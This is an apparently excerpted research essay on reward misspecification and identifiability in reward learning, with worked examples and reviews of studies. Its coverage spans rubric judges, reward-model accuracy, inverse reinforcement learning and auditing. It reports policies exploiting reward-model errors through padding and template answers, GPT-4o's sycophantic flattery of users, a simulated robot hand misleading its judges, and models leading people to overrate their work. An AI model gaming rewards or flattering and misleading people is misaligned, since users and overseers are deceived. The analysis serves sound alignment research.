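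Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this. A judge that was always 10 points too generous would raise its whole curve by 10 points, but this could not make one curve fall while the other rose. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, for example if it was too harsh on answers that looked like templates. The empty content of the late answers makes this less likely, but no people graded them to check.

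A misspecified target is the most plausible cause here. The training judge graded every new answer directly, so the reward did not depend on extrapolating from a fixed set of judgments. This judge often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected but rarely did the reverse, so more grades from it would have repeated the same mistakes. Poor transfer from training prompts to test prompts may have contributed to the fall in quality, but it doesn't explain why the two judges disagreed more and more about the same answers.

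The researchers also tried removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only when that criterion is included. The table compares training with the full rubric to training with about half of the criteria dropped. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Later gap between judges |
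|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline. On the science questions, the gold score still fell by 16.4 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. This is consistent with random omission making the judge's errors harder to exploit without correcting them. The medical improvement is small, and each condition was run only once. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower gold score than the full rubric, perhaps because too few criteria remained to describe a good answer.

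### Scoring answers with a single number

The formula for the reward can also be misspecified. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that quality has several dimensions and no single score can represent it. The Bradley–Terry model, for instance, can't describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that a crude scoring rule can compress a valid proof and a fabricated one into the same score, and optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce.

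Umer and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model and a three-dimensional model to the same preference data, then trained policies against each. On a standard test of open-ended answers, adjusted for length, the policy trained against the three-dimensional model beat the reference answers 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.9 per cent for the best policy trained against the Bradley–Terry model with a standard reinforcement learning method.

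Changing the formula while keeping the data the same is a good way to look for this kind of misspecification. But the new method also put the three dimensions on a common scale and adjusted their weights whenever one began to dominate. With two older training methods, the three-dimensional model gave lower length-adjusted results than the Bradley–Terry model. The improvement therefore seems to have come from how the new method used the dimensions, so the experiment can't show that the single score was the main problem.

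### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is a test of predictive adequacy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model had to pick the one correct answer out of four. Its accuracy predicted the quality of answers chosen by best-of-n well. For reinforcement learning, accuracy helped but was not enough. Even with a reward model that scored well on the benchmark, the policy could turn out much worse if the two came from different families of language models.

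Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of a reward model's scores as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training progresses slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the initial policy tends to produce. A reward model could therefore rank every answer correctly and still be of little use for training.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and show that some errors help. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more probable. During training, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

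π(y) × (reward of y − average reward of the policy).

Suppose a policy gives a bad answer 89 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 10 per cent and an excellent one 1 per cent, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.06. Each answer's logit initially changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The mediocre answer's logit therefore grows at 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044, and the excellent answer's at only 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094, so training moves the policy mostly toward the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can remain stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

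Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −0.1, below the bad one. The average becomes 0, the mediocre answer's logit falls at a rate of 0.01, and the excellent answer's rises at the same rate. The error has made the reward model less accurate but more useful. Some other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the initial policy almost never gives, provided training doesn't last too long.

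The proofs cover a single prompt and exact calculations of each training step, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on several families of language models. They designed accuracy measures that account for how much each wrong ranking would harm training. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

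A reward model can lead to a poor policy by making training slow, even if it never rewards a bad answer, so a weak correlation between accuracy and policy quality isn't always evidence of ambiguity. Researchers have to check the learned reward to tell whether slow training is the cause. If the learned reward rises while quality falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors, but if both barely move, slow training is more likely.

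*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a case that looks like exploitation. When developers trained a policy against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the reward rose mainly because the answers got longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable and the policy's style-adjusted score was higher. Scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark on which most good reward models exceed 90 per cent, did not reliably predict which reward model would produce the best policy. The larger model may have learned more from the preference data or started with better assumptions from its earlier training, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

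### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

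A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. The company's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

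The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This points mainly to a misspecified target. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the company wanted something different from what its users rewarded. More ratings of the same kind would have measured users' approval more precisely without removing that difference. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a similar problem in an experiment where a policy exploited biases that the reward model had learned from people's evaluations.

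People in the user trials were responding to the new model's own answers, so their approval suggests that a lack of judgments about such answers was not the whole problem. But the trials were small and may have missed harms that were rare or slow to appear, so there could still have been a shortage of data.

OpenAI also doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Such an experiment would have required training the same update without the ratings and comparing how sycophantic the two models were. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

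## Can prior knowledge or new data settle what the first data leave open?

Whether a quantity is identified depends on the kind of data. More blood samples will never show what share of a drug the liver removes and what share the kidneys do, but a urine sample will. People can therefore try to resolve an ambiguity with a different kind of measurement, or with prior knowledge that rules out some of the candidates. Both remedies also exist for reward models, but most of the new data come from the same people whose errors caused part of the problem.

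### New measurements in calibration

Simulators often produce several outputs that depend on the same parameters. In *Improving Identifiability in Model Calibration Using Multiple Responses*, Arendt, Apley and colleagues (2012) propose measuring several of these outputs together to help separate the parameters from the discrepancy. A wrong parameter value then fits the data only if the discrepancy compensates for it in every measured output.

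This doesn't overturn the proof that θ is unidentified, because any value of θ can still fit if each output has the right discrepancy. But it does make wrong values less probable under the prior, provided the simulator's faults differ between outputs. For example, suppose the simple machine had a second output that depended on β and that the simulator described perfectly. A least-squares fit that weighted both outputs equally would put β at about 0.61, closer to the true value of 0.65 than the 0.565 estimated from work alone. If friction distorted the second output in the same way as the first, the estimate would stay at 0.565.

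Engineers can estimate before an experiment how much it will reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. *A Preposterior Analysis to Predict Identifiability in Experimental Calibration of Computer Models* does this with simulations, and in its examples the forecasts were reasonably close to the uncertainty actually found. *Multi-response Approach to Improving Identifiability in Model Calibration* uses such forecasts to choose which outputs to measure. These forecasts cover only the precision of the estimates, though, and a precise estimate can still be wrong, as White and colleagues found when they ran experiments chosen to estimate every parameter precisely.

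Measuring under new conditions can help more than measuring new outputs. A vacuum has no drag, so two accurate heights of a ball falling there would determine both its initial velocity and the gravitational acceleration. An engineer who only wants the simple machine's output at x = 6 can run it at 6 without learning β.

### Behaviour in several environments

The same approach works for inferring a person's rewards from their behaviour over time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person chooses better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness λ, and that an observer knows exactly how often they choose each one. They prove that the reward for action a in state s must then have the form

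r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state),

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and γ is the discount rate. The function v, the long-run value of being in each state, can be anything at all. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free.

The remaining freedom exists because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. An observer can separate the two by watching people who have the same rewards but discount the future differently. For example, the robot can reach its charger directly, for a reward of 8, or through a corridor, for 0 and then 10. In an earlier example, these rewards became 4 for the direct route and 5 and then 0 for the corridor, which did not change the corridor's advantage at a discount rate of 0.9.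 The table shows how much better the corridor is at three discount rates, and how often an operator with λ = 1 would choose it.

| Discount rate | Original rewards | Changed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | better by 1 (chosen 73% of the time) | better by 1 (73%) |
| 0.89 | better by 0.9 (71%) | better by 1 (73%) |
| 0.5 | worse by 3 (5%) | better by 1 (73%) |

Write E for the reward for entering the corridor, L for leaving it and D for the direct route. Behaviour at the two rates 0.9 and 0.5 gives

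E + 0.9L − D = 1 and E + 0.5L − D = −3.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4L = 4, so L is 10 and E − D is −8. Only a constant added to both E and D remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any choice.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing experts with two different discount rates, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, generally determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two or three such experts are enough. A known deadline can serve the same purpose if the rewards stay the same over time, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches.

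Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the observed behaviour do not become large errors in the reward. With discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the observer would have to distinguish a 71 per cent chance from a 73 per cent chance, which takes about 2,000 observed choices. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, a handful of choices would be enough. The observer must also know the discount rates, and the people must have the same rewards.

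Prior knowledge can take the place of the second environment. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalizes this to fixing the average reward under some reference policy, and shows that doing so leaves a single reward function. But that function is the true one only if the assumption is true, which the data can't confirm.

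They also show that some uses need no such assumption. To compare two policies in the environment where the data arose, an analyst can use the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. If an operator picks the corridor 73 per cent of the time, the corridor scores −0.31 and the direct route −1.31, and the difference of 1 is correct. The assumption matters when the environment or the discount rate changes.

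For a language model that answers single prompts, a new kind of comparison can serve as the second environment. If longer answers were always better in the original data, a few hundred comparisons of padded and unpadded answers of equal quality would reveal the weight on length. Developers have to suspect that length is a problem before they can design this test.

### Anchor ratings

Comparisons also leave open how much people disagree about an answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which different people's rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

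Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Doubling every r and every s changes nothing, and neither does adding a constant to every r.

Their remedy is to ask two further questions about single answers: is this answer above a low threshold τ₁, and is it above a higher one τ₂? Let z₁ and z₂ be the values of t at which Φ(t) equals the shares of people who say yes. Then

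s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69 per cent of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 31 per cent place it above the higher one, r is 0.5 and s is 1. If the shares for a second answer are 98 and 2 per cent, r is again 0.5 but s is about 0.24. People choosing between the two answers would split evenly, so we could not tell from their choices that the first is controversial and the second is mediocre by general agreement.

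The proof covers only the kinds of answers that people have rated, so it doesn't show how to score unfamiliar kinds. It also assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds.

In their experiments, Fang and colleagues used AI systems to produce the anchor ratings. They scored each answer with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores. With one set of human comparisons, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 73.2 per cent without anchors to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent with them. But on another benchmark, one anchored version reached only 58.2 per cent, compared with 59.3 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. They also trained a small language model against each reward model and scored its answers with a separate gold reward model. The answers soon got worse when the reward model had no anchors, but not when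 it had them.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that identification caused the improvement. The anchors also added a strong AI system's rating of every answer, which could have improved an ordinary reward model too. If that system overrates confident answers, its anchor ratings will pass on the error.

### Bayesian auditing in rounds

Another approach is to track the range of reward functions that still fit the data and see how it shrinks. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried this on a case where the true reward was known. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the models' behaviour. Their data were pairs of texts, one from the model before training and one from after, and they treated the later text as preferred. They modelled the reward as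 a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of the text.

They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For a model with about a billion parameters, the posterior narrowed and the predictions improved in every round. They then trained the original model against the inferred rewards. The model trained with the first round's reward avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. When trained with rewards from later rounds, it stayed on topic and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the classifier itself.

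Bou and colleagues describe this as reducing non-identifiability. But every round added the same kind of data, which would not make an unidentified quantity any less uncertain under the definition used here. The later rounds must therefore have reduced uncertainty that came from having too little data.

Their measure of progress can't distinguish the two. It is the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which tracks the volume of the range of rewards. In the length example, comparisons determine the sum of the two weights, a + c, but not their difference, a − c. If the variance of the sum falls from 1 to 0.01 and the variance of the difference stays at 1, the determinant falls a hundredfold, which counts as progress, although the policy can still exploit length exactly as before.

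Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by treating the weights as independent, which could make it look narrower still. Suppose that a and c each start with a variance of 1, and that the data measure their sum with an error variance of 1/k. The exact variance of each weight is then (1 + k)/(1 + 2k), which never falls below 0.5. The best approximation with independent weights, by the criterion they use, has a variance of 1/(1 + k). With k = 99, the approximate variance is 0.01 and the exact variance is 0.50. An auditor would see confident estimates of both weights when the data had determined only their sum. A safer check would be to report the uncertainty of the reward differences that a policy could exploit.

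The posterior was still useful for finding unfamiliar text. The variance of a text's score rose with its distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, though this partly follows from the formula for the variance of a weighted sum. Developers could use this variance to choose which answers people should judge next.

### New judgments of the optimized policy's answers

The most direct way to fix poor coverage is to ask people about the answers the optimized policy gives. In the padding example, where the reward model gave length a weight of 0.5, people can compare the policy's padded answers with unpadded ones of the same quality. If they care only about quality, they will choose each kind equally often. The refitted weight on length will then fall to zero, and the next policy will pad no more often than the reference policy.

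Repeating this in every round also keeps the bound on the average error from compounding the way it did over three rounds of best-of-16 selection. Developers need to keep collecting judgments because each new policy may exploit a different feature that the reward model overrates.

New judgments don't remove a bias the judges still have. Suppose people slightly favour length, by 0.1 per unit. They will choose an answer with 10 units of padding 73 per cent of the time, and the weight on length will settle at 0.1 no matter how many rounds follow. A policy that learns to add 50 units then gains as much learned reward as the first policy did by adding 10.

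Yang and colleagues' rubric experiment comes close to testing this. Their AI judge graded the policy's latest answers at every step of training, yet its grades drifted away from those of the stronger judge.

### How accurate a model of human error must be

If developers knew how judges err, they could correct for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means developers can't learn this from behaviour alone. They have to assume a model of human error, which will never be exactly right. Researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong model does.

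Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any data and any assumed model of the person, the person's true behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model, as measured by KL divergence, and the inferred reward could still be badly wrong.

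Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1 and whose reward depends on a parameter θ, where a θ near 1 means that the person likes high numbers. The observer's model of the person misses one quirk. If θ is below 0.001, the person is about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number within a minute distance of 0.9. That distance can be so small that the quirk hardly ever affects a choice, so the model is almost perfect on average. But if the person picks 0.9, the observer concludes that θ is high, when the choice is actually strong evidence that θ is very low. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data happen to fall.

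The encouraging theorem is

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person and the model).

A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter bound on the error. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the error it allows requires cutting the model's divergence to a quarter. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of each choice singles out a parameter value. The theorem requires c to be positive, which roughly means that as a parameter rises, an action never becomes less attractive and then more attractive again.

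That condition excludes ambiguities like the one between quality and length. Changing a − c does not affect any choice, so the constant c in the theorem is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is identifiable and treat ambiguity as a separate subject.

Their experiments had a single unknown number. In one, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and an observer inferred the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect play got the position wrong, and the error shrank steadily as the researchers replaced that assumption with a model that imitated the players. This is good evidence that better models of people help when the data already determine the reward.

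In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) drop the assumption that the reward is identifiable and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Their measure is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite.

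By this measure, no standard model of behaviour guarantees a good inference if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. One reason is that opposite preferences can produce nearly identical behaviour. If a person's reward for A exceeds that for B by 0.001, they choose A 50.025 per cent of the time, and if B is better by the same amount, they choose A 49.975 per cent of the time. Mistaking one preference for the other can still do harm, because the difference in reward is small only relative to the randomness of the person's choices. Someone who chooses erratically can produce the same percentages when a lot is at stake.

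A slightly wrong discount rate can do as much damage. Suppose the robot's operator has a discount rate of 0.9 and finds the corridor better than the direct route by 1, but the observer assumes a rate of 0.89. The observer could explain the behaviour with a reward of 8,901 for entering the corridor, −10,000 for leaving it and 0 for the direct route, because 8,901 − 0.89 × 10,000 = 1. At the correct rate of 0.9, those rewards make the corridor worse by 99. Skalse and Abate prove that a similar problem arises for any error in the discount rate, however small, and for any error about the effects of actions. Misjudging how randomly the person acts does no harm, as long as the mistake is the same everywhere.

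These theorems show that large errors are possible, but an observer might reasonably dismiss a pair of enormous rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could help, if the true reward is among those left. Putting facts about friction into the prior for the simple machine works the same way. The results about discounting and about the effects of actions also matter less for reward models that score whole answers, because a judge who compares two finished answers isn't planning ahead.

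So the two papers are compatible. Improving the model of human error helps when the data and some sound restrictions already determine the reward, but otherwise a nearly correct model guarantees very little.

### Modelling what judges believe

Many human errors are about facts. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand sometimes earned the reward by hovering between the ball and the camera. The judges wanted the right behavior but were mistaken about what had happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed the system did.

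They describe behaviour by a list of features, each with a value to the judge. The judge's score is the sum of the values of the features the judge believes are present. Suppose a judge gives 4 points to a program that seems correct and documented, and 1 point to a program that seems documented but broken. Documentation is then worth 1 point and correctness 3. If the first program was actually broken, ordinary reward learning would teach the system that broken, documented programs are worth 4 points. Developers who modelled the judge's beliefs would instead value that program at 1 point.

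Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If every program the judge sees seems either both correct and documented or neither, we can infer from the scores only that the two features are worth 4 together, which is the same ambiguity as with quality and length.

Developers can use a more flexible model of the judge's beliefs instead of an exact one, as long as it can represent everything the true model could and its own ambiguity disappears. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and it replaces one difficulty with another, because someone has to know what the judge believed and what actually happened.

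### Fallible judges and measuring instruments

The deepest difference between the two fields seems to be in what new data measure. An engineer who doubts a prediction at x = 6 can eventually run the machine there and measure its actual output, plus noise that averages out. Developers who doubt a reward model's score for a strange new answer can ask people to judge it, but those judgments reflect the true reward plus the judges' bias. Optimization also favours answers for which that bias is large. Lang and Forré cite studies in which language models led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs, so more judgments from those people would have confirmed the mistake.

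Engineers and developers differ less sharply than this contrast suggests. Instruments have systematic errors too, and engineers trust them because they can check them against something independent, as when they test a thermometer in melting ice. Engineers also can't always take the measurement they need. For example, nobody can observe the climate of 2100 before deciding how much fuel to burn. But engineers often have an independent check that arrives in time, and developers often don't.

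For some tasks, developers can check users' approval against thorough tests. Suppose that users approve of 90 per cent of a policy's programs. Developers test a random 400 of them, and 240 pass. This shows that only about 60 per cent of the programs work, give or take 5 points, and developers don't need a theory of why users are too generous to find this out. The sample has to come from the current policy, because the users' bias may be much smaller on the programs they saw before. Developers also need to keep some tests out of training, because a policy trained against a test can learn to exploit whatever the test fails to cover.

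Helping the judges is a weaker remedy, but it applies more widely. A person who overlooks a mistake in a long proof may recognize it when someone points to the line. Such help works when errors are hard to find but easy to confirm. It works less well if the helper is an AI system trained on the same judgments, since it may miss the same mistakes, just as every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded lists.

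Neither remedy helps much when the outcome comes too late or when there is no outcome apart from people's opinions. It may take ten years to learn whether advice about changing careers was good. No test can establish whether a reply to a grieving person was kind. Developers can ask for opinions formed more slowly and with better information, which may well be closer to what people value, but developers have nothing else to check those opinions against.
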